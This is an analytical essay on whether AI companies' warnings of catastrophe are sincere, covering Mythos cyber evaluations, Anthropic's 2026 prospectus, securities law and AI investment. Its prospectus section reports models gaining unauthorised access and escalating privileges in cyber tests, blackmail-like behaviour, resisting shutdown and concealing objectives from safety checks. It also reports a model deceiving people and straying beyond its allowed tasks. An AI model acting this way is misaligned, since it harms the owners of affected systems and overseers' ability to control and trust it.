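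Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws, and an attacker needs to do both. Finding a flaw means noticing, for example, a line of code that an outsider could use to corrupt a computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out the exact input that corrupts the memory and lets the attacker take control.

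The claim about exploitation held up. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models because some testers had used an early internal version of Mythos and both models were already close to the highest possible score on several tests. The gap was clear on harder tests. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of the British institute's simulated networks in three of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

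The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But these organisations had also begun searching much harder, with a great deal of free computing, so they could have found more flaws even if their tools were no better than the year before.

Two other findings suggest that older tools were already good at detecting flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a widely used program that people and AI tools had already checked many times, Mythos found only one new flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did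 better than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers, but the model didn't find any new types of flaw.

Epoch AI's best guess was that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lay mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. That would save a security team many hours, but it wouldn't be the leap Anthropic described. Testers who didn't work for Anthropic did find a large jump in a skill more directly dangerous than finding flaws, so the accusation of pure hype was wrong. When Epoch AI published, the announcement was half confirmed and half unproven. Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* answered critics who thought his own explanatory video had been too alarmist, and put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at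 50/50.

Restricting the model cost Anthropic more than a press release would have, because it gave up sales to most customers while OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5. But the sacrifice was short. On June 9, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced that a model of the same class was going on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic might also have limited access anyway if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Outsiders soon got into the restricted model without permission, which a commentator quoted by RUSI, a British defence institute, called "a humiliation" for a company that presents itself as the responsible one.

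### The warnings and share filings of June 2026

*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that, within about two weeks in late May and June, the two companies warned that AI was advancing faster than anyone could control, released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free use and filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic's warnings included a paper on AI systems that help build their successors. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

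Events at busy companies often coincide by chance, so the sequence is weaker evidence than it looks. If a laboratory released a major model every two months and published its warnings on random dates, about one warning in four would still fall in the same fortnight as a release. A share filing is much rarer than a release, so its timing is more suspicious. But to show that the filing mattered, one would have to show that the companies' warnings became more frequent or more dramatic as it approached, and Stan doesn't compare that fortnight with any other.

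Hypocrisy is also different from insincerity. Someone who warns about a race but stays in it may be lying about the danger, or may believe that dropping out would leave the race to less careful people. Anthropic has always given the second explanation. That belief is very convenient for an AI company, and the dates of its press releases can't show whether Amodei holds it.

### What warnings have cost

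OpenAI has delayed products on safety grounds. On September 28, 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what its developers intend. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was allowed to do. These are also product defects, so even a company with no fear of catastrophe might have held the model back. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which suggests that it lost weeks of sales and perhaps little more.

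The company had also paused training of its most advanced models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. A spokesperson mentioned the pause when the reporter asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. She was using the pause to reassure the public, and it was reassuring because the company was giving something up.

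OpenAI's behaviour that month also doesn't fit well with Burry's theory that companies warn to raise their share price. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Altman called a stock market listing "ill-advised" while Anthropic pursued one at a valuation of $2 trillion. The two companies were giving similar warnings, so an imminent share sale can't fully explain them. Altman may have had other reasons to wait.

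Anthropic's warnings have hurt it mainly in politics. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) recounts that Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture in reply to an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark, who described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company.

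A week after the accusation, Amodei stressed in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) how strongly he agreed with Vice President Vance about AI's benefits, while still promising to speak honestly about its risks. The advertising account predicts this change of emphasis under pressure. But he didn't withdraw the warnings, and by September 2026 he was calling for companies to slow down. President Trump dismissed such talk as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

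Early in 2026 Anthropic also fell out with the Defense Department over its refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. National Review (2026) discussed the dispute as a conflict between national security, individual liberty and private property. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was restricting uses of existing systems, so the dispute is little evidence about its forecasts of catastrophe. But the company accepted the loss of a large customer over a safety rule, which would be an unusual marketing strategy, though its stand may have won it admirers elsewhere.

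Another decision that year, by contrast, fits the advertising account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had contained a costly promise, which Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute summarized as a commitment to stop building systems if their abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. If the warnings are advertising, one would expect a company to make a promise that helps its brand and drop it when it might have to keep it. Anthropic's defenders can reply that one company's pause does little for safety if its rivals carry on, but that was just as true when Anthropic made the promise.

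Amodei's later proposal that the whole industry slow down would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than pausing alone, because its competitors would have to slow down too. The proposal fits both accounts, since someone who thinks pausing alone is useless would ask everyone to pause, and so would the leader of a company that was already ahead.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026, saying that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Giving up a job is a greater sacrifice than signing a letter, so it is a stronger signal of concern. Anthropic responded by comparing itself with its competitors, saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’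 as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They said Anthropic uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests.

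The signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include people who would normally oppose each other in a debate about AI. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction, and Holly Elmore founded PauseAI's American branch. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Joseph Jacks invests in open-source companies. The Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the mathematician Peter Scholze also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

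The signers disagree about whether the warnings are true. Soares presumably objects that Anthropic describes a real danger and then adds to it. An accelerationist is more likely to think that the company exaggerates the danger and uses the fear to gain power over everyone else's AI. Both can sign a statement that Anthropic's words and actions don't match, because it doesn't specify which of the two is wrong. The breadth of the coalition is good evidence that Anthropic's safety brand irritates many kinds of people, but poor evidence that the warnings are insincere, since many of the signers give the same warnings themselves.

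Some of them also have commercial interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's AI company and now runs another, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models. The organisers released their statement when Anthropic's share sale would bring it the most attention. If good timing proved that a warning was advertising, this statement would be advertising too. The Center for AI Safety also organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed, so it is very unlikely to be accusing him of taking the danger too seriously.

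### Why a commercial benefit doesn't show a motive

A warning of catastrophe could help an AI company sell its products whether or not the warning is true. That commercial benefit is a reason to check the warning with independent sources, but it doesn't show whether the warning is true or whether the company believes it.

A commercially useful warning barely helps distinguish sincere executives from cynical ones, because both would give it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cynical executive would give such a warning nine times in 10 and a sincere one eight times in 10. Someone who started at a 50 percent chance of sincerity should move to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.9), or 47 percent, after hearing the warning. Now suppose that a sincere executive would give up a large contract over a safety rule four times in 10, and a cynic one time in 10. Seeing an executive do that should raise the chance of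 sincerity from 50 percent to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 percent.

The market also affects whose warnings get public attention. A founder whose warnings drove away every investor wouldn't be running one of the world's most valuable companies, so the executives the public hears from are mostly people whose warnings didn't ruin their businesses. This would be true even if all of them were sincere. Someone can also come to a belief honestly, then repeat it more often and examine it less carefully because it is profitable.

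Commercial interest can also lead people to dismiss danger. At a conference in September 2026, Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for the opposite, saying "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026, quoting the Guardian). Nvidia sells the chips used to develop AI, so Huang has a financial interest in faster development. A reader who ignored everyone with a financial interest would have to ignore both men, and this would not help the reader judge the danger.

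*AGI Hype* is suspicious of the industry but concedes that "it is impossible to present evidence on their intentions". That goes a bit too far, because actions against a company's own interests and opinions shared in private are evidence, even if they don't settle the matter. But some of the most important objections to the companies don't depend on motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected that the head of the company winning the race was proposing how to regulate it.

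## What AI companies tell investors under securities law

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks. The prospectus is part of Form S-1, a registration statement filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, while an executive can predict almost anything in an essay at little legal risk. Comparing a company's prospectus with its executives' essays shows which claims the company repeats when a mistake could cost it money.

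Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Some weeks earlier, The State of AI had pointed out that the company had been able to talk about existential risk for five years with unusually little consequence, and that its officers and directors would now have to sign a document setting out the risks. The prospectus is therefore a useful test of the company's warnings, although securities law holds companies to a much stricter standard for promises than for warnings.

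### How the law treats promises and warnings

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contains a false statement of an important fact, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and they usually don't have to show that they read the document. Directors, the officers who sign and the banks that run the sale can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't use this defence.

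A company can owe investors billions of dollars if its prospectus is misleading. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each in November. If the price fell to $50 and a court found the prospectus misleading, investors who still held all those shares could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had another cause.

The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements made in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. It can apply to statements in interviews and essays. But an investor who sues under the rule has to prove that the speaker lied or was reckless, so a founder who sincerely tells a podcast that AGI is two years away is unlikely to be held liable if the prediction turns out to be wrong.

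Judges also dismiss legal claims over puffery, which is praise too vague or too obviously promotional for a reasonable investor to rely on. "We will change the world" is puffery, but "Our system takes orders without human help" is not, because someone can check it. Many statements about AGI are closer to puffery, partly because there is no agreed test for whether a system is AGI.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because events prove it wrong. The company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would need. A company that wrote "We believe AGI will arrive by 2028" would therefore have to believe it, and could be liable if its own researchers had just advised it otherwise.

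In 1995 Congress shielded companies already on the stock market from many private lawsuits over their forecasts, provided they add meaningful warnings or the investor can't prove they knew the forecast was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. A company going public has no record of public reporting and knows far more about itself than the buyers do. Microsoft therefore has protection for projections on an earnings call that Anthropic lacked for those in its prospectus. Judges may still excuse a forecast in an IPO if specific warnings accompany it, which gives lawyers another reason to write warnings.

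Securities law gives AI companies plenty of reasons to warn investors about dangers. SEC rules require a section on risk factors, the important things that make an investment risky. Investors may sue if a company leaves out a risk and the harm occurs, but they have no loss to claim for if it warns of a disaster that never happens. Lawyers therefore list nearly every risk they can think of, so a long list is weak evidence that anyone at the company is worried about those dangers.

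A company can mislead investors by saying that something might happen when it already has, as a federal appeals court held in 2023 in a case about Facebook's handling of user data. Statements about past events are therefore often the most useful parts of an AI company's risk factors.

### Anthropic's risk factors

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. It also states that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders who object to how the company balances these interests can't outvote them on those matters.

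In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's 2012 prospectus. But the second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum. Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which few people see as a threat to civilisation, so most of the length of Anthropic's section probably comes from legal caution.

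In September, with a prospectus expected within weeks, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how lawyers would word a risk factor about ending civilisation. Anthropic's S-1 words it conditionally, saying that without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledges this concern exists even "within our organization".

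The passages about past events are more specific. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also reported that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist shutdown.

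Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". The models increasingly carry out the company's research, including safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine the work meant to detect such behavior. Anthropic added that insurers, perhaps even the entire insurance industry, might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

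Other warnings concern more ordinary losses. A serious accident at any leading AI company could lead to a public backlash and strict regulation that hurt Anthropic even if its own models were not involved. The dispute with the Defense Department could make customers delay purchases or demand stronger contract terms. By October, a federal district court had largely sided with Anthropic, an appeals panel had upheld the department's supply-chain designation, and Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

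### Growth, self-improvement and market size

Anthropic's business plan depends on the rapid progress it warns about. The company told investors that its success depends largely on developing the most capable models, and that these models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core plan as "closing the loop", in which AI systems build better ones. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this.

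A week after the first filing, Anthropic added a warning that came close to a timeline. It said that, based on its internal estimates and expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic also admitted that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*).

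The new sentence appeared among the risks, but many investors would have read it as good news, because a company whose AI greatly speeds up its own research may soon have better products than anyone else. Critics have this kind of statement in mind when they call warnings advertising. But the sentence was also a checkable claim about what Anthropic's staff had estimated, and because it was in a prospectus, Anthropic would be liable if they had made no such estimate.

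Anthropic's contracts are better evidence of its expectations than the risk factors it lists. In the same amendment, the company reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, so Anthropic would lose a lot of money if it had overestimated AI's growth. Its willingness to take that risk suggests that it expects AI to become far more useful, but not that it expects AGI by a particular year or fears catastrophe.

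Before the filing, journalists reported that Anthropic was preparing to describe its potential market as worth $30 trillion. Fortune (2026) put that at nearly 40 percent of the value of the US stock market. This figure, called a total addressable market, estimates what a company could sell if it won every possible customer. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* likened Anthropic's method of "counting work" to Uber's earlier practice of counting every car journey.

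The $30 trillion figure makes sense only if AI can eventually do a large share of what people are paid to do, so it is something like an AGI claim. The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki told Fortune that Claude's market is the labour market for programming, since Claude arguably does programmers' work from start to finish. He added that companies could turn to specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems, which would limit Anthropic's share. An investor who bought because of the $30 trillion figure would find it hard to sue over it, because the figure describes possible sales rather than expected ones. Anthropic's revenue over those nine months was about 0.1 percent of that amount.

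### What Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere

Outside the prospectus, Anthropic's leaders give probabilities and dates for severe AI risks. Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. In September 2026 he warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that month that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

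The prospectus sentence on existential risk gives no probability or date, although Anthropic's chief executive thinks the odds may be as high as one in four. Someone who read only that sentence could reasonably suppose that the company's lawyers had included a remote possibility for completeness.

Anthropic has also been more exact about self-improvement in public than in its risk factors. In June, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Claude produced more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter, as Nolan (2026) reported. They warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. In the risk factor on the same subject, Anthropic says its models write "a large and growing share of our code".

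Anthropic also describes its hopes for AI differently to investors. The "powerful AI" in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* can write extremely good novels and direct experiments. In the risk factors, Anthropic describes similar independence as a danger, since AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The video for its roadshow, the series of presentations that a company gives to potential buyers of its shares, was more cheerful. In it, Amodei said that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if "we do this right", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also said that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully. Investors can sue over roadshow statements as well, but a hope stated with a condition carries very little legal risk.

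Mowshowitz, who shares many of AI safety researchers' fears, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He noted that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering problems. He also thought it was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his view, Anthropic wanted to present a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

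He is right that the prospectus is milder than what Amodei and Hubinger say in public. It's less clear that Anthropic meant to play down the danger, since lawyers write nearly all risk factors in this impersonal, conditional style. The passages on concealed objectives and compromised safety research are also hard to describe as ordinary engineering problems. Anthropic could hardly have hidden Amodei's estimate either, since it was public.

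Still, it is surprising that Anthropic toned down its warnings in the sales document. Lawyers had every reason to include the frightening numbers, which would have made it harder for investors to claim later that nobody had warned them. If the warnings were mainly meant to attract investors, the sales document was also the natural place for the most dramatic ones. Toning them down counts somewhat against the idea that frightening warnings help sell shares, or at least suggests that Anthropic and its banks didn't think they do. A cynic could answer that the public statements had already attracted investors.

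### SpaceX's prospectus and OpenAI's warning

Elon Musk's SpaceX, which by then included his AI company, xAI, went public in June 2026. Risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing, about half Anthropic's share. Some were commercial risks from features that the company had chosen to sell in xAI's chatbot, Grok. SpaceX warned that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could produce explicit or abusive content, damage the company's reputation and bring lawsuits.

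SpaceX was bolder about its opportunities, estimating its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, almost as much as the figure reported for Anthropic. The two companies have very different public attitudes to danger, so the similar figures suggest that a company's incentive to make big promises doesn't depend on how much it warns about danger.

OpenAI's best-known warning to investors, stranger than anything in either prospectus, dates from when it still capped their profits. OpenAI advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It said they could lose all their money, and that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". In 2019, Altman told an audience that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to make a return for investors.

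OpenAI gave that warning to people buying into a private company, so Section 11 didn't apply, though the anti-fraud rules did. After the warning, an investor who lost everything would have had little basis for claiming that OpenAI had broken a promise. Investors who believed that money might lose its meaning could also take the warning as a sign that the company was attempting something immense. Investors kept buying, though presumably few of them saw their investment as a donation, and by 2026 they were valuing OpenAI at $852 billion. Parekh reports that OpenAI is now expected to go public in 2027. Its lawyers will then have to decide whether to list the possibility that money loses its meaning as a risk factor.

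### The sale at $83

On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of the range. Eight days later it sold 980 million at $83, raising about $81 billion. Of that, $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, notes that this was more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised. Seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, which carry no votes.

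The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, compared with $965 billion in a private funding round in May. The $1.5 trillion figure is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees. The shares already outstanding were worth about $1.1 trillion, based on the share counts in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026).

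Buyers had been able to read about existential risk for more than three weeks, and about imminent acceleration for more than two. They still wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell, at a higher price than it had proposed, even though a leadership shake-up at Nvidia and a backlash against data centres were unsettling the market for AI companies. A company can therefore use such language and still find buyers for its shares.

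The warnings may have affected the price, but nobody knows what investors would have paid without them. Anthropic's final valuation was below both the $2 trillion the company had reportedly sought and SpaceX's $1.77 trillion. Fear could explain part of that shortfall, but so could the $567 million operating loss in the third quarter or the founders' control of the votes.

Growth alone could explain the demand. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier, and its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Investors will overlook a lot in a company growing that fast. They also seem to have watched sales closely. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's valuation on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent on news of its third-quarter revenue, which had grown by nearly half in three months but more slowly than before.

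Anyone likely to buy the shares had also heard Amodei talk about catastrophe for years, so the warnings in the prospectus may have changed few minds. Extinction would wipe out every other investment too, so an investor would be no safer selling Anthropic and buying shares in a supermarket chain. The risks that should lower Anthropic's share price relative to others are those that would leave the rest of the economy intact, such as a ruinous lawsuit or a law that stopped it from releasing its best model.

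The share price also doesn't show whether buyers ignored the warnings or liked them. Some investors may have taken "existential risk" as proof of powerful technology, which would have raised the price, while others may have been frightened away, which would have lowered it. SpaceX sold its shares just as successfully with much milder warnings about AI, but it also has a rocket business, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

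### Penalties for false AI claims

US regulators have punished companies for lying about AI. They call this "AI washing", after "greenwashing", the exaggeration of environmental virtues. The SEC brought its first cases under that label in March 2024, against two investment advisers.

| Target | Claim that regulators called false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | It used its clients' data in machine learning to choose investments | $225,000 penalty |
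| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | $175,000 penalty |
| Founder of Joonko, 2024 | Its AI recruiting service had many large customers | Civil and criminal charges over at least $21 million raised |
| Rimar Capital and two executives, 2024 | It traded for clients with AI | $310,000 in penalties |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | Order to stop, no penalty |
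| Founder of Nate, 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases automatically | Civil and criminal charges over more than $42 million raised |

Consumer regulators have brought similar cases. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 to settle with the Federal Trade Commission.

All of these cases were about what a product or company was doing at the time, which investigators could check, and none concerned AGI. Prosecutors said, for example, that Nate's automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing the purchases by hand. The companies were also small. A $225,000 penalty would be trivial to Anthropic or OpenAI, for which shareholder lawsuits are a greater risk.

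A case over an AGI forecast would be much harder to bring. The SEC would have to show that an executive who predicted AGI within two years didn't believe it, or knew of facts that made the prediction misleading. An internal message giving a much later date for AGI might be enough. Without such evidence, the executive could say the prediction was an honest opinion.

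## Whether AGI expectations move investment and share prices

Investors paid more for Anthropic's shares in November 2026 than the company had first asked, but its rapid sales growth could explain that even if they didn't expect AGI. Expectations of AGI may not explain the wider AI boom either. Technology companies are spending heavily on AI while their executives talk about AGI, but they would probably do both if AI were simply a very good business.

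### What the money buys and why

In the third quarter of 2025, a third of US business investment went into software, data centres and information-processing equipment. That was the highest share since 1947, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026). But the category also includes ordinary office laptops. Data centres, which are easier to connect with AI, made up only 1 percent of business investment, so official statistics leave AI's share very uncertain.

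Company accounts are a better guide to spending. Amazon spent $34.2 billion on capital projects in that quarter, and Alphabet, which owns Google, spent $24 billion, mostly on servers, data centres and networking. Some commitments for later years are far larger, including Anthropic's, which total about $895 billion over roughly two decades.

Someone might invest in AI for any of three reasons. Customers may already be paying enough to justify the investment. The investor may expect ordinary growth, with more customers buying more of the same kind of product. Or the investor may be betting on AGI, either because they believe it is coming or because even a small chance of owning part of a company that replaces most human labour seems worth the price.

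Anthropic's commitments aren't necessarily a bet on AGI. Spread evenly over 20 years, they would cost about $45 billion a year. Randall reports that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, up from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025. The payments probably won't be even, and Anthropic has many other costs, but a few more years of fast but ordinary growth might cover the payments.

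A share price alone doesn't show how much of a company's value investors attribute to AGI. For example, investors might value a company at $1 trillion because they all expect ordinary growth worth that much. They might also value it at $1 trillion if they saw a 90 percent chance of ordinary growth worth $700 billion and a 10 percent chance of AGI worth $3.7 trillion (0.9 × 700 + 0.1 × 3,700 = 1,000). In the second case, more than a third of the price would depend on AGI, even though investors thought it unlikely.

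The reasons for spending also become harder to separate as money passes between companies. Alphabet told investors that it was spending because of demand from cloud customers and opportunities for growth. But AI laboratories are cloud customers too, and OpenAI alone has promised Microsoft $250 billion. If a laboratory rents servers because it expects to build AGI, the rental looks like ordinary demand to the cloud company.

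Reported profits can also depend on expectations about AI companies. According to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026), Amazon's results for the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its main business, mostly from its investments in Anthropic. That income presumably reflects a higher estimate of Anthropic's value, so anyone who bought Amazon shares for the company's current profits was relying partly on other people's expectations for Anthropic.

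Investors rarely say directly what they are buying, and their statements are harder to find than those of executives. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports how two well-known analysts, Gil Luria and Dan Ives, explained their thinking when AI shares fell in September 2026. They talked about demand for data centres, cash flow and competition. The closest either came to AGI was Luria's remark that the big cloud companies would keep building if AI continued to improve exponentially.

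People closer to the AI laboratories are more explicit. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), the economist says people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars because they believe something like another Industrial Revolution is coming soon. Betting on AGI may therefore be common among people who found and fund AI laboratories but much rarer among Amazon shareholders.

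### What executives say on earnings calls

The data company FactSet counts how many companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, mention "AI" on their quarterly calls with investors to discuss results. It found 117 for the first quarter of 2023 and 177 for the second (FactSet, 2023), and 306 for the third quarter of 2025 (Butters, 2025). *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”* (Butters, 2026) reports a record 337 for the first quarter of 2026, or 68 percent of the calls.

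The search term was "AI", not "AGI", so a bank that mentioned its new AI chatbot counted the same as Microsoft. Among financial companies, 92 percent mentioned AI, compared with 97 percent of information technology companies.

FactSet also compared the share prices of companies that mentioned AI with those of companies that didn't. The results in the table come from that report and an earlier one, *More Than 65% of S&P 500 Earnings Calls for Q4 Cited “AI”* (Butters, 2026).

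| Report | Price change measured | Mentioned AI | Didn't mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Average since September 30, 2025 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| March 2026 | Average since December 31, 2025 | 1.5% | 5.6% |
| June 2026 | Average since December 31, 2025 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| June 2026 | Median since December 31, 2025 | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| June 2026 | Average since March 31, 2026 | 12.7% | 2.6% |

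In March, these figures could have supported the argument that talking about AI hurts a company's share price. By June, the averages supported the opposite argument because some companies that mentioned AI had made very large gains, but the median company that mentioned AI had still done slightly worse than the median company that hadn't.

None of these comparisons can show an effect. Technology companies are especially likely to mention AI, so the figures partly compare technology with other industries. The June report also covers calls from March 15 onward but measures some price changes from December 31, so part of each of those changes came before the calls.

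The San Francisco Fed looked at investment rather than share prices. Its economists scored each company's earnings call by counting the positive words in sentences about AI, subtracting the negative ones, and dividing by the total number of sentences in the call. They classed a company as positive about AI if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average since 2012. By the third quarter of 2025, almost a quarter of listed companies met that threshold, up from almost none in 2016.

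In the first three quarters of 2025, AI-positive companies' investment grew roughly 25 percentage points faster than other companies' investment. AI-positive companies accounted for all the growth in capital spending since the start of 2024, while other companies' spending shrank slightly. But optimism was much more common than extra investment. AI-positive companies added 11 percentage points to investment growth in 2025, and 10 of those points came from the largest 1 percent of companies, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

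The four giants invested much more, but smaller companies that were also enthusiastic about AI did not, which suggests that enthusiasm alone doesn't make companies invest. Many of these smaller companies rent computing from the giants, so their enthusiasm may have led the giants to build. Investment could also lead to enthusiasm, since an executive who has just approved a $20 billion data centre is likely to speak well of AI on the next earnings call. In 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, investment grew more slowly at AI-positive companies than at others, though there could still be a delayed effect because data centres take time to plan and build.

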